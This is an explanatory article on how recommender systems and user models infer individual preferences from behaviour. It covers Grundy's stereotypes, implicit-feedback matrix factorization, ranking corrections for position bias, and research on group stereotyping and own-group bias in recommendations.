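# Inferring a User's Preferences from Behaviour, and the Risk of Group Stereotyping

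## What user profiles, implicit feedback and stereotypes are

User modelling is the branch of computing that estimates what an individual user knows, wants or likes, so that a program can behave differently for different people. Recommender systems, which pick films, songs or products to show, depend on it, and so do chatbots that adjust their answers to the person asking. A program starts with very little evidence about any one user, so it usually fills the gaps with what is typical of similar people. An early example is Grundy, a program that played librarian and suggested novels, which the computer scientist Elaine Rich designed and described in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). The survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024) counts Grundy's technique among the earliest successful ones in the field.

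### How Grundy modelled a reader

A new user typed a name and then a few words of self-description. In the sample session that Rich printed, the user was John Greene. Before he had said anything about books, the name "John" alone activated a stored description labelled MAN, which assigned him a fairly high tolerance for violence and suffering, a liking for thrills, suspense and fast plots, and a negative score for romance.

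Rich called such a description a stereotype, which she later defined as a purely descriptive list of traits that often occur together. Each stereotype is a set of triples, each containing an attribute, a value and a rating. Most values run from −5 to +5, and the rating, from 0 to 1000, expresses confidence that a person who fits the stereotype has the trait. SPORTS-PERSON, for example, gives thrill a value of 5 with a rating of 700, and romance a value of −5 with a rating of 500. ANY-PERSON, at the top of the hierarchy, applies to everybody and supplies middling values with ratings so low that almost any other information replaces them.

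A trigger links an event to a stereotype and has its own rating for how likely the stereotype is to fit. When a user reported not watching television, a trigger with a rating of 800 activated the NON-TV-PERSON stereotype, which predicted an educated and serious reader. Rich noted beside this entry that the person might simply be unable to afford a television.

Grundy's record of one person, the user synopsis, adds a fourth item to each triple, the reasons for the entry. One synopsis in the paper describes a user who had told Grundy that she was a feminist and an intellectual. Her liking for romance had a value of 3 and a rating of 696, and the only reason recorded was the stereotype WOMAN, which Grundy had activated from her first name. Her piety had a value of −3 and a rating of only 423, because the three stereotypes behind it disagreed. Grundy settled numerical disagreements with an average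 weighted by rating, so a prediction of −5 rated 800 and a prediction of +1 rated 400 would combine to −3. Partial pooling, which mixes a person's own data with a group average, is a related statistical method. In a second paper, *Users are individuals* (1983), Rich proposed an order of precedence for the evidence: direct answers first, then inferences from behaviour, then stereotypes.

Grundy used its stored reasons to find the mistake when a suggestion failed. It offered John *Earth Angels*, a novel about a girl who goes through Catholic schools and nearly becomes a nun. John had described himself as Jewish, from which Grundy had inferred liberal politics and an interest in religious questions. When he turned the book down, Grundy checked its reasons one at a time, starting with the least certain. The first three questions were about the depth of the characters, the amount of romance and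 the politics. The fourth, about the relationship of man to God, revealed the mistake, and Grundy corrected the entry. After John said he had read and liked *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Grundy could infer some of his tastes directly from the features of that book.

Users' reactions also changed the stereotypes themselves. This mattered because Rich had written the first versions from intuition, without data on readers. When a new fact about a user bore on a stereotype's prediction, Grundy computed

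new value = (constant × old value + value from the new evidence) / (constant + 1)

With a constant of 9, for instance, one reader with a score of 0 for suspense would lower a stereotype's suspense score from 5 to 4.5. Grundy also raised the confidence rating of a prediction when it was confirmed and lowered it when it was contradicted. It adjusted the trigger's rating too, because it could not determine whether the stereotype was wrong or had been applied to the wrong person.

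The MAN stereotype, which Grundy used most, changed considerably. Its scores for speed and suspense fell because the men who tried Grundy were university faculty and graduate students with a taste for philosophical novels and classics. Rich found this encouraging, and the new version did describe the men on that campus better. But it still described a group, so a male professor who wanted only thrillers would now have started from a worse guess than before. Rich also noticed that early guesses tend to last. Grundy gave them no formal priority, but they affected its later questions and suggestions, so they had more influence than later evidence.

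### How well it worked

Twenty-three people used Grundy in the test. At the end of each conversation, it also suggested some books at random as a control. Users judged 102 of the 141 suggestions from the user model to be good (72%), compared with 54 of the 114 random ones (47%). Rich reported a p-value below 10⁻⁹. An ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.00005, which is weaker evidence but still hard to explain by chance.

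The cause of the difference is less certain. Grundy used the model to choose both a book and which of its features to mention. In the random condition it chose both at random, so some of the gain may come from better descriptions of the books rather than better choices. The test also compared the whole model with no model at all, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the stereotypes and how much from each person's own answers.

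One small table in the 1979 paper gives evidence about the stereotypes alone. Grundy had used them to infer that ten users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine confirmed it. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that all predicted the interest (scientist, artist and contemplative) but was definitely not interested. Since agreement between stereotypes raises the confidence rating, this false entry probably had one of the highest ratings of the ten. The nine confirmations are limited evidence for the stereotypes, because the table omits the other thirteen users, and in a group of academics most of them may have shared the interest too.

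### Feedback, profiles and the cold start

Grundy got much of its evidence by asking users. Explicit feedback is a rating, choice or statement that a person gives to express a preference, such as a thumbs-up on a film. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as evidence of preference even though the person was not giving a rating, such as watching the film to the end. Netflix's recommender uses both thumbs ratings and implicit feedback, including which titles a member starts, whether they finish them and how long they watch.

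Explicit feedback is the clearer signal, but most people do not bother to rate things consistently. Implicit feedback accumulates on its own but is much harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes, for example, that a click can be an accident, a purchase can be a gift, and a person who never touched an item may never have seen it. Conversation also produces implicit feedback. Rich pointed out in 1983 that a user who rewords a request probably did not get what they wanted from the first answer.

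A user profile is what a system stores or computes about one person to predict what that person wants. Both Grundy's synopsis and the notes that some chatbots keep from earlier conversations are user profiles. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised language models, distinguishes the profile from the preference behind a particular request. The profile exists before the request and stays the same across requests, while the preference can change each time. For example, a grocery service may correctly list a customer as vegetarian, but if it relied on that profile alone, it would get the order wrong in a week when the customer wants a leg of lamb for visiting parents.

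In a cold start, a system has little or no data about a new user. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to new items. A new Netflix member can pick a few favourite titles. If they skip this step, the service begins with a popular and varied selection. What the member then watches supersedes this starting point.

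Like ANY-PERSON in Grundy, the popular selection uses the average of all users when the system has no information about a person. Netflix says that it doesn't use age or gender in its recommendations, but it does use the behaviour of members with similar tastes, so a group can still affect the estimate of a person's preferences without a demographic label.

### Preference models and the Bradley-Terry formula

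A preference model is a learned model that predicts which of several options a person would prefer. A music app can use one to choose which of two songs to play next. A reward model is a preference model that scores a language model's responses. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its responses.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, describes the standard construction. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Developers convert a language model so that it outputs a single number for each response, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

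P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

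Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more.

The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 always want the brief answer to a question and 10 always want the detailed one. The best-fitting difference in scores is about 2.2, which predicts a 90% chance that each person will choose the brief answer. This matches the group's overall rate but favours the wrong answer for the ten who want detail. A personalised model also takes the user's profile as input, which makes it possible to distinguish the two groups.

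### What counts as stereotyping

Rich's stereotypes were entries in a database. Stereotyping is the act of applying expectations about a group to a person without evidence about that person, or despite evidence to the contrary. A shop assistant who leads a 70-year-old man to the simplest phones before he speaks is stereotyping without evidence. If the man then asks about camera sensors and the assistant keeps showing him simple phones, the assistant is stereotyping despite the evidence. Grundy stereotyped John Greene without evidence about him, and the questions it asked after a user rejected a book were a safeguard against stereotyping despite the evidence.

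In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, a study of language models, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) use "stereotyping" to mean applying group prototypes to individuals regardless of individual evidence, and say explicitly that this implies no intentional bias. Erin Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), counts any judgement of a person by real or apparent group membership as stereotyping, so the generalisation behind it can be true. In one of her cases, a lost five-year-old in a grocery store sees someone in a uniform and expects help. The child is stereotyping, but Beeghly finds it hard to believe that the child has done anything wrong. Beeghly also argues that someone can fail to treat a woman as an individual by presuming that she is empathetic, even if most women are. Whether a group-based default is acceptable therefore depends on more than its accuracy, and a program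 that starts from one has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Two errors that are easy to confuse

A system can go wrong by treating a person as a typical member of a group. It can also predict less accurately for people from small groups than for everyone else. A small group may be demographic, or its members may share an unusual taste, like free-jazz listeners on a service used mostly by pop fans.

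A hypothetical streaming service has 900 younger and 100 older subscribers and has to predict whether each prefers comedy or drama. Among the younger subscribers, 80% prefer comedy, and among the older ones, 80% prefer drama. The service predicts comedy for every younger subscriber and drama for every older one, whatever they have watched. It is right for 720 of the 900 and 80 of the 100. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, so the smaller group is no worse off, but for 200 people the service has predicted their group's majority preference, which they don't share.

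Now suppose the service ignores age and relies on viewing histories. Most of its data come from younger people, so it interprets their histories well but often misinterprets the films that older people watch. It is right for 90% of the younger subscribers and 65% of the older ones. Among the older ones, it misjudges 28 of the 80 who prefer drama and 7 of the 20 who prefer comedy, which is 35% of each group. The service is worse at predicting what older people like, but it does not favour drama when judging them. Its overall accuracy has still risen from 80% to 87.5%.

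*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of research on algorithmic harms, similarly separates stereotyping, which it classes as a representational harm, from unequal performance, which it classes as a quality-of-service harm. One of its examples of unequal performance is speech recognition with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Such errors can occur even if the system encodes no expectation about what a speaker is like.

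The two harms can also occur together. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, sorted 43 existing tests of language software by the harms they capture. Some capture only stereotyping, some only quality of service, and at least one captures both. They warn that failing to separate the harms makes each harder to measure. The distinction matters for the streaming service because more data from older subscribers would help only the second version. In the first version, the same data would just confirm that 80% of older people prefer drama, and the service would keep recommending drama to the other 20%.

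## How clicks, skips and viewing time become an estimate of taste

Grundy asked its users questions, but most recommenders now rely on logs of behaviour. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) presents about eleven months of logs from one million users of the streaming service Yandex Music. Each listening record gives a user number, a track number, a time, the track's length, the percentage played and whether the listen came from a recommendation. The logs contain 4.65 billion listens and 89 million likes, or about 52 listens for every like.

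Mira is a hypothetical user of a music streaming service. In one month she plays a cello suite ten times and a jazz ballad once, always to the end. She skips a techno track after 5% of its length. Her log has no entry for a certain folk song. The recommender has to use records like these to predict her interest in millions of tracks, nearly all of which she has never played.

### A short list of numbers for each user and track

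Listening data can be arranged in a table with a row for every user and a column for every track. For the Yandex data, the table would have 9.4 trillion cells, and the listens would fill at most 0.05% of them. Matrix factorization predicts the values of the empty cells. It gives each user and each track a vector, which is a short list of numbers. To predict a user's interest in a track, it multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results.

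If each vector has two numbers, Mira's might be (0.9, 0.2) and the folk song's (0.8, 0.1). Her predicted interest in the song is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For a metal track with the vector (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the folk song ranks higher.

Training starts with arbitrary numbers in each vector and adjusts them until the predictions fit the log as well as possible. No one chooses what each number represents, so one position might separate acoustic from electronic music, while another might match nothing a listener could name. With 100 numbers per vector, about a billion numbers replace the 9.4 trillion cells. That is too few to store every cell separately, so tracks with similar audiences end up with similar vectors, which lets the method predict Mira's interest in a track she has never played.

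### How plays become confidence

Most early work on matrix factorization for recommenders used star ratings. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) adapted it to television viewing. The paper argued that repeated viewing makes it more certain that a person likes a programme but, unlike a rating, doesn't show how much. Someone may watch a favourite film once and a series they merely like every week.

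They therefore converted each count into two values. If r is the number of complete viewings, with 0.7 for 70% of a programme, then the preference p is 1 when r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence c is 1 + 40r. The constant 40 worked well in their experiments. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

loss = sum over all users and items of c × (p − predicted interest)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers in the vectors)

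The λ term penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting accidents in the log. Suppose that partway through training the model predicts an interest of 0.5 in all four of Mira's tracks. The first part of the loss is then:

| Track | r | p | c | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello suite, ten plays | 10 | 1 | 401 | 100.25 |
| Jazz ballad, one play | 1 | 1 | 41 | 10.25 |
| Techno track, skipped at 5% | 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
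| Folk song, no plays | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The cello suite and the jazz ballad both have a target of 1, but an error on the cello suite counts almost ten times as much as the same error on the ballad. The folk song has a target of 0 with very little weight, so the model can still predict high interest in it if Mira's other plays support that prediction.

The formula handles the techno track poorly because it treats a skip as weak evidence of liking. Hu and colleagues noted that a system can require a minimum amount of viewing before it records a preference. In one of their tests, Ploshkin and colleagues counted a listen as positive only if the person played at least half the track. But if a system drops shorter listens, it can't distinguish the techno track, which Mira skipped, from the folk song, which she never heard. *Considering Durations and Replays to Improve Music Recommender Systems*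 (2017) instead counts a track as disliked if the user has skipped it at least once. About 30% of the tracks in its data met this definition, which the paper describes as debatable.

Each unplayed track has little influence, but there are many of them. Suppose Mira had played one acoustic track ten times and left 1,000 nearly identical ones unplayed. If the model had to give all 1,001 tracks the same score, the best fit (ignoring λ) would be 401/1,401, or about 0.29. With only one play, it would be 41/1,041, or about 0.04. These low values matter less than they seem, because the recommender only has to rank tracks in the right order.

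Hu and colleagues found the vectors by holding the item vectors fixed and solving for the best user vectors, then doing the reverse. About ten rounds of this were usually enough.

The test used data from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. For each box, the model ranked all the programmes, and the test measured the average position of those watched in the following week, leaving out programmes the household had already seen. A perfect ranking would score 0% and a random one 50%. Ranking by popularity scored 16.5%, a method based on similar programmes scored 10.7%, and the full model scored 8.4% with 200 numbers per vector. With 100 numbers, the full model scored 8.6%, compared with 10.5% for yes-or-no preferences without confidence weights and 13.4% for raw counts. Most of the gain over the similar-programmes method therefore came from the weights.

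It is less clear that counting repeated viewings helped. This test used a logarithmic formula instead of 40r because some programmes had hundreds of recorded viewings. It gives ten viewings only about 12% more weight than one, and gives watching 1% of a programme about three quarters of the weight of watching all of it. The weights therefore mainly separated programmes people had watched, even briefly, from those they had not.

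Viewing time needed another correction because people leave televisions on. Hu and colleagues halved the recorded viewing time of the third programme in a row on one channel and cut that of the fifth to about 2%. The data also did not separate the people in a household. Predictions were no better for heavy viewers than for moderate ones, and they suggested that several people were sharing the heavily used televisions, which would make each profile a mixture of their tastes.

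### Learning which item ranks higher

If unplayed items are treated as zeros, a model flexible enough to fit the log perfectly would predict 0 for all of them. It could not rank them, yet those are the items the system may later recommend. Penalties such as the λ term prevent this, but *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) describes a more direct solution. Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which dates from 2009, learns from pairs of items by assuming that a user prefers an item they chose to one they did not.

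Mira played the cello suite and the jazz ballad but not the folk song, so her log yields the pairs "cello suite above folk song" and "jazz ballad above folk song". It yields no pair for two tracks she has played, or for two she hasn't. The model estimates the probability that she prefers a track she played to one she didn't by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the two tracks' scores. These scores are specific to Mira and can come from matrix factorization, where each score is the dot product of her vector and the track's vector.

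Training repeatedly draws a random user, an item they chose and one they did not, then raises the chosen item's score relative to the other's. The size of the change depends on how wrong the model was. If the cello suite already scores 3 points above the folk song, the probability is 0.95 and the change is proportional to the remaining 0.05. If it scores 1 point below, the probability is 0.27 and the change is proportional to 0.73. Random sampling matters because there are so many pairs. One test dataset, from an online shop, had 10,000 customers, 4,000 products and about 427,000 purchases, which makes roughly 1.7 billion pairs. The "Bayesian" part is an assumption, made before seeing any data, that the numbers in the vectors are probably close to zero. It has the same effect as the λ term.

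The method assumes less about the folk song than recording a zero would, since Mira may like the song and still prefer the cello suite. But its basic form discards information by counting ten plays the same as one.

Rendle and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 Netflix users, using only which films each person had rated and not the stars they gave. Matrix factorization trained on pairs needed only 8 numbers per vector to match the weighted method of Hu and colleagues with 128. They calculated that no single ranking for all users could put more than 88% of the test pairs in the right order. Even a simple method based on similar items did better, which is strong evidence that the logs contained information about individual taste.

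### What recommenders use in 2025 and 2026

A lot of later work derives from these two methods, and researchers still use them for comparison. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) calls the weighted model of Hu and colleagues a competitive benchmark. The survey *GR-LLMs* (2025) places matrix factorization in the first of three generations of recommenders, before deep learning and generative recommendation.

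Ploshkin and colleagues compared old and newer methods on the Yandex logs, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives the most credit for putting the right tracks near the top of a list of ten. On the full dataset, a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, scored 0.065, Bayesian Personalized Ranking 0.041, the weighted model 0.039 and a popularity ranking 0.018. Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which learns from pairs, had almost none of the large advantage over the weighted model that Rendle and colleagues had found. The transformer's lead depended on the amount of data. In a sample of 10,000 users, it scored 0.075, slightly below the 0.078 of a much older method that compares tracks by their shared listeners.

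The social network X also uses transformers in its "For You" feed. According to its documentation (X, 2026), a search stage turns a user's history into one vector and each post into another, then multiplies them as matrix factorization does. For each post found, a transformer predicts the probability of 15 reactions, including liking it, replying, pausing on it and marking it "not interested", rather than reducing every reaction to a single yes or no. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking the author.

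X chooses the weights, so the ranking also depends on how much the company values each reaction. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A 10% chance of a reply used to add 1.35 points to a post's score and now adds 0.5, even if the user's behaviour is the same. Published code does not always reveal such choices. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the company's 2025 release and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out.

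A generative recommender chooses an item by generating its code one part at a time, much as a language model generates words. The first part might correspond to smartphones and a later part to a particular phone. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that runs such models at Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose apps average 400 million daily users. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, cites deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta in which these codes improved cold-start performance.

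Many services still use a chain of separate models that find candidates and then rank them. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which one generative model replaced a chain with more than 15 sources of candidates. The number of active users rose by 1.41%. This is evidence that people used the service more, but not necessarily that the model estimated their tastes better.

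### Why a missing click is ambiguous

Newer models still have to learn from incomplete logs. Mira may have no entry for the folk song because she dislikes folk music, or because the service never showed it to her. Hu and colleagues note that television viewers may miss a programme because, among other reasons, a favourite is on another channel at the same time. Exposure bias is the error that results when a system treats items people never saw as items they rejected.

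The recommender can add to this bias. In the Yandex logs, 49% of listens came from recommendations. If an early estimate kept folk songs out of Mira's recommendations, she would probably play fewer of them, and in the next round of training the missing plays would count as weak evidence that she dislikes folk.

A person can also miss an item that is on the screen. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) describes position bias as the tendency of higher-ranked results to attract more clicks even when they are not the most relevant. A system that treats those clicks as evidence of relevance will keep such results at the top.

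### Correcting for what people examined

Suppose a music service displays two albums 1,000 times each, one at the top of the page and one lower down. People notice the top album 80% of the time and the lower one 20% of the time. If the top album gets 40 clicks and the lower one gets 20, people clicked the top album 5% of the 800 times they noticed it and the lower one 10% of the 200 times they noticed it. People who notice the lower album are therefore twice as likely to click it, although total clicks make the top album look twice as appealing.

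Inverse propensity weighting builds this correction into training. The propensity is the probability that a person examined the item, and each click counts as 1 divided by that probability. A click on the top album counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one on the lower album counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted totals are 50 and 100, which estimate how many clicks each album would have received if people had examined it every time.

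*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied the method to search results. To estimate the propensities on a search engine for scientific articles, the researchers swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. For example, if the same article gets clicks from 10% of users at the top and 3% at position eight, then people examine position eight about 30% as often as the top. In the real data, the lowest such rate was about 12%. After training on 21 days of weighted clicks, their system significantly outperformed the site's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison.

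In simulations where the relevant results were known, extra clicks hardly improved the ranking without the correction, because the new data had the same bias as the old. With the correction, performance approached that of a system trained on complete human judgements.

The simple version of the correction assumes that position alone determines whether people examine an item, so a striking album cover makes no difference. It also assumes that position does not affect whether people click on an item once they have examined it. This second assumption fails if people click on the top result because they trust the ranking. The correction can still work with some accidental clicks, as long as people are more likely to click on a relevant item than an irrelevant one. Every relevant item must also have some chance of being examined, because the correction works by weighting clicks, and Mira cannot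 click on a folk song that the service never shows her.

A propensity estimated from all users is a group average as well. If Mira always reads the whole page, her clicks on the two albums should count equally, but weighting by the average would still count her click on the lower album four times as much as her click on the top one.

The method becomes unstable when propensities are very small. If people examine an item on only 1% of 1,000 displays, there are 10 examinations and each click counts as 100. One click gives an estimated rate of 10%, and a second, perhaps accidental, doubles it to 20%. If the true rate is 10%, there is still about a 35% chance of no clicks, which gives an estimate of zero. The estimate is also wrong when the propensity is wrong. If people examine the item 2% of the time but the system uses 1%, every click counts twice as much as it should.

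Joachims and colleagues found that underestimating small propensities could be harmful, while overestimating them was tolerable. With little data, the uncorrected method performed better than the corrected one. A common remedy is to set a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, no click can count as more than 10 clicks, so a single accidental click does less damage. However, some of the original bias against rarely examined items returns.

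### How other people's tastes enter the prediction

As with Netflix's recommendations, none of these calculations requires Mira's age or gender, but they depend heavily on what other people have played.

One method ignores how tracks sound and compares them by their shared listeners. A common measure of similarity is the number of people who played both tracks, divided by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. If 100 people played the cello suite, 100 played a piano sonata and 60 played both, the similarity is 60/√(100 × 100) = 0.6. If a film theme has 400 listeners and shares 40 of them with the cello suite, the similarity is 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2. Mira's plays of the cello suite therefore raise the sonata's score three times as much as the film theme's.

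In matrix factorization, the influence of other listeners is hidden in the vectors. Hu and colleagues showed how to rewrite a prediction as a sum over the things a user has already watched, which let them explain each recommendation. For one viewer, five programmes, including Batman and Superman cartoons, accounted for 40% of the prediction for *Spider-Man*. The same algebra, applied to the item's vector instead of the user's, gives a sum over people:

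Mira's predicted interest in the folk song = sum over everyone who played it of (their similarity to Mira × the confidence weight of their plays)

The model calculates the similarity from the users' vectors. A listener who resembles Mira and has played the song ten times raises her score for the song a lot, while someone with very different tastes may add nothing to the score or lower it.

If most people who play cello suites are over 60, many of Mira's neighbours in taste will be too, even if she is 25. If those neighbours also play a lot of 1960s pop, the recommender may suggest it to her without storing anyone's age. Her plays of the cello suite are evidence about her, but little evidence of whether she likes 1960s pop. If she plays other things instead, her vector can move away from those neighbours. When few people share her combination of tastes, the recommender has fewer close neighbours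 to learn from, which is one source of mainstream bias.

Some systems use information about the person as well as their behaviour. At Kuaishou, the generative models' inputs include recent behaviour, long-term interests and what Yang and colleagues call "static user information".

*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) tested how much a list of recommendations reveals about the person who receives it. On MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, the best predictions of gender were right 76% of the time, but guessing "man" every time would do nearly as well because about 72% of the people in the dataset are men. The result for age was stronger because the best method chose the right one of seven age groups 47% of the time, compared with about 35% for always guessing the largest group.

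## When quick behaviour misstates what a person wants

Weighting clicks by position corrects for what people noticed, but it still treats each click as a sign of what the person wants. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that someone who chooses one thing over another prefers it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, cite the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 statement of this assumption and argue that it often fails for the behaviour that recommenders learn from.

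### The inversion problem

Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so keeps only a few small bags in the house. Because the owner finishes every bag quickly, the pantry orders bigger ones. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour. Inferring the mental state requires a theory of how it produced the behaviour. They compare this to sonar, which calculates distance from the time a sound takes to return. If the sound takes two seconds and travels at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away, because the sound covered the distance twice. But the speed depends on the water's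 temperature, pressure and salinity. A crew that assumed the wrong speed would get the wrong distance from every ping, however many it collected. Similarly, another year of data would improve the pantry's predictions of eating but would not reveal the owner's regret.

They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose after deliberating, and they accept that nobody can measure this perfectly. They also note that quick responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had practice in a predictable setting. A listener who has heard thousands of songs may be right to skip one after three seconds, so a system can't discount everything people do quickly.

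Partial solutions can still help. Kleinberg and colleagues count correcting for position bias as one, because it uses a fact about how people read lists to interpret their clicks.

### Rushed choices in a film experiment

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied the tendency to favour one's own group, which earlier psychological research had found to be stronger in quick decisions. In their model, a post has a value u to the user. The probability of a click is the logistic function of u if the author belongs to the user's own group, and of u × (1 − b) if not, where b is larger when the user acts quickly. Suppose a user values two posts equally, with u = 1. The own-group post has a 73% chance of a click. The other has a 71% chance if b is 0.1 and a 62% chance if b is 0.5, so a recommender that ranks by clicks would put it second. (The formula only works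 for posts with a positive u. For a negative u, the same b would raise the chance of a click.)

In their first experiment, 981 people in the US chose four films from a set of 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender, so the films themselves could not explain a preference for recommenders of the participant's own race or gender. About half the participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The rest had 15 minutes and a slower clock. On average, the rushed group took 3.8 minutes and the unrushed group 5.7.

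The researchers then trained one recommender on rushed choices and another on unrushed ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of held-out participants. The inputs included the race and gender of both the participant and the person recommending the film. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men.

| Choices | Own-group advantage in people's choices (percentage points) | Own-group advantage in the recommender's ranking (places) |
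|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unrushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Experiment 1, rushed | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Experiment 2, unrushed | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

In the first experiment, time pressure added 2.1 points to the bias in people's choices, with a standard error of 1.0, which is just significant at the 5% level. In the second, neither group of participants showed a significant bias, and the estimated bias was slightly lower under time pressure. These figures come from the paper's regressions, but the first effect is given as 1.4 points in its text. Weighting the two experiments by their precision gives an average effect of about 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.8, which could easily be chance.

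The recommenders in the second experiment nevertheless favoured own-group films, and the one trained on rushed choices favoured them more. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. But a model can also learn an accidental difference in its training data and apply it consistently to new users. The rankings are therefore better evidence that recommenders can magnify small differences than that haste caused them.

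A third experiment tested how such a ranking affects later choices, using 757 white men, all of them rushed. The own-group advantage in their choices was 0.8 points when the films were in random order and 4.3 points when a recommender trained on the rushed choices from the second experiment set the order.

The effect of time pressure needs a larger test, and Agan (2025) registered one, also titled *Automating Automaticity*. The plan was to recruit 3,200 white men and compare unrushed choices with a five-minute limit in one half of the sample and a one-minute limit in the other. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results. In April 2026, EconPapers' *Details about Diag Davenport* still listed the 2023 paper as a working paper.

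### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook products. News Feed ranks posts, including those by a user's friends, while People You May Know suggests new friends. The researchers expected more bias in News Feed because people scroll through posts quickly but think more before adding a friend. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating more about friend suggestions than about posts on all nine measures, with a difference of 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

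For the US audit, 662 users shared their screens in video interviews. Research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each News Feed and the apparent race of the people who posted. Users rated each person's post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Of these users, 436 also went through their first 60 friend suggestions. The audit in India compared Hindus and Muslims. The table shows how many places higher Facebook ranked posts or people from a user's own group after the researchers accounted for users' ratings.

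| Audit | Users | Own-group advantage (places) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, News Feed | 662 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| US, People You May Know | 436 | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.2 |
| India, News Feed | 183 | 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| India, People You May Know | 172 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.8 |

In the US News Feed, a post ranked higher if its author was of the user's own race, by about as many places as if the user had rated it 0.7 standard deviations higher. Users' ratings hardly differed by the author's race, with 25.1% of own-race posts and 24.9% of other posts in the top quarter of ratings.

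Based on the US results, the difference between the two products is probably real. The evidence from India is weaker, because the range for friend suggestions includes a bias almost as large as the estimate for News Feed.

Agan and colleagues acknowledge that even a clear difference between the products would not establish that quick behaviour caused it. One product ranks posts, many of them by people the user already knows, and the other ranks potential friends. They may also use different data and rules, which the researchers could not inspect. The ratings also measured different things. For friend suggestions, users rated how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted to add them. If Facebook favoured people of the user's own race because they were more familiar, accounting for familiarity would hide that.

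Closeness might also explain the News Feed result. In a smaller sample, the advantage was still about 1.2 places when posts by family were excluded. But a user's closest friends may also tend to share the user's race, and News Feed may rank their posts higher because the user deliberately interacts with them more.

### How a reflex becomes a stereotype

A recommender can also let some users' reflexes affect what other users see. Suppose 100 users each click on 20% of the posts by members of their own group. Eighty of them also click on 20% of the posts from outside their group, while the other 20 click on only 10% of those posts. The average click rate for posts from outside the group is then 18%. A recommender that relies on these averages would rank own-group posts higher for all 100 users.

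For the 80, this is stereotyping despite the evidence, because their own clicks show no such preference. For the 20, the recommender does have evidence, but their clicks may be reflexive. Some of them might say, if asked, that they want to see both groups' posts equally. Their profiles would then contain a group preference that they reject on reflection, and more such clicks would make the system more confident in it. The friends whose posts move down the page are also judged by their group.

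Agan and colleagues propose asking a small sample of users what they want, learning which kinds of content people click on more or less than their answers imply, and adjusting everyone's rankings to correct for the difference. The platform would not need to label the groups in advance. It could also compare behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. If the advantage users give their own group is 6 points for quick taps and 4 for written comments, it is probably smaller for fully considered choices. But two figures aren't enough to tell whether it would be 3 points or zero, so Kleinberg and colleagues want a mathematical model of the psychology.

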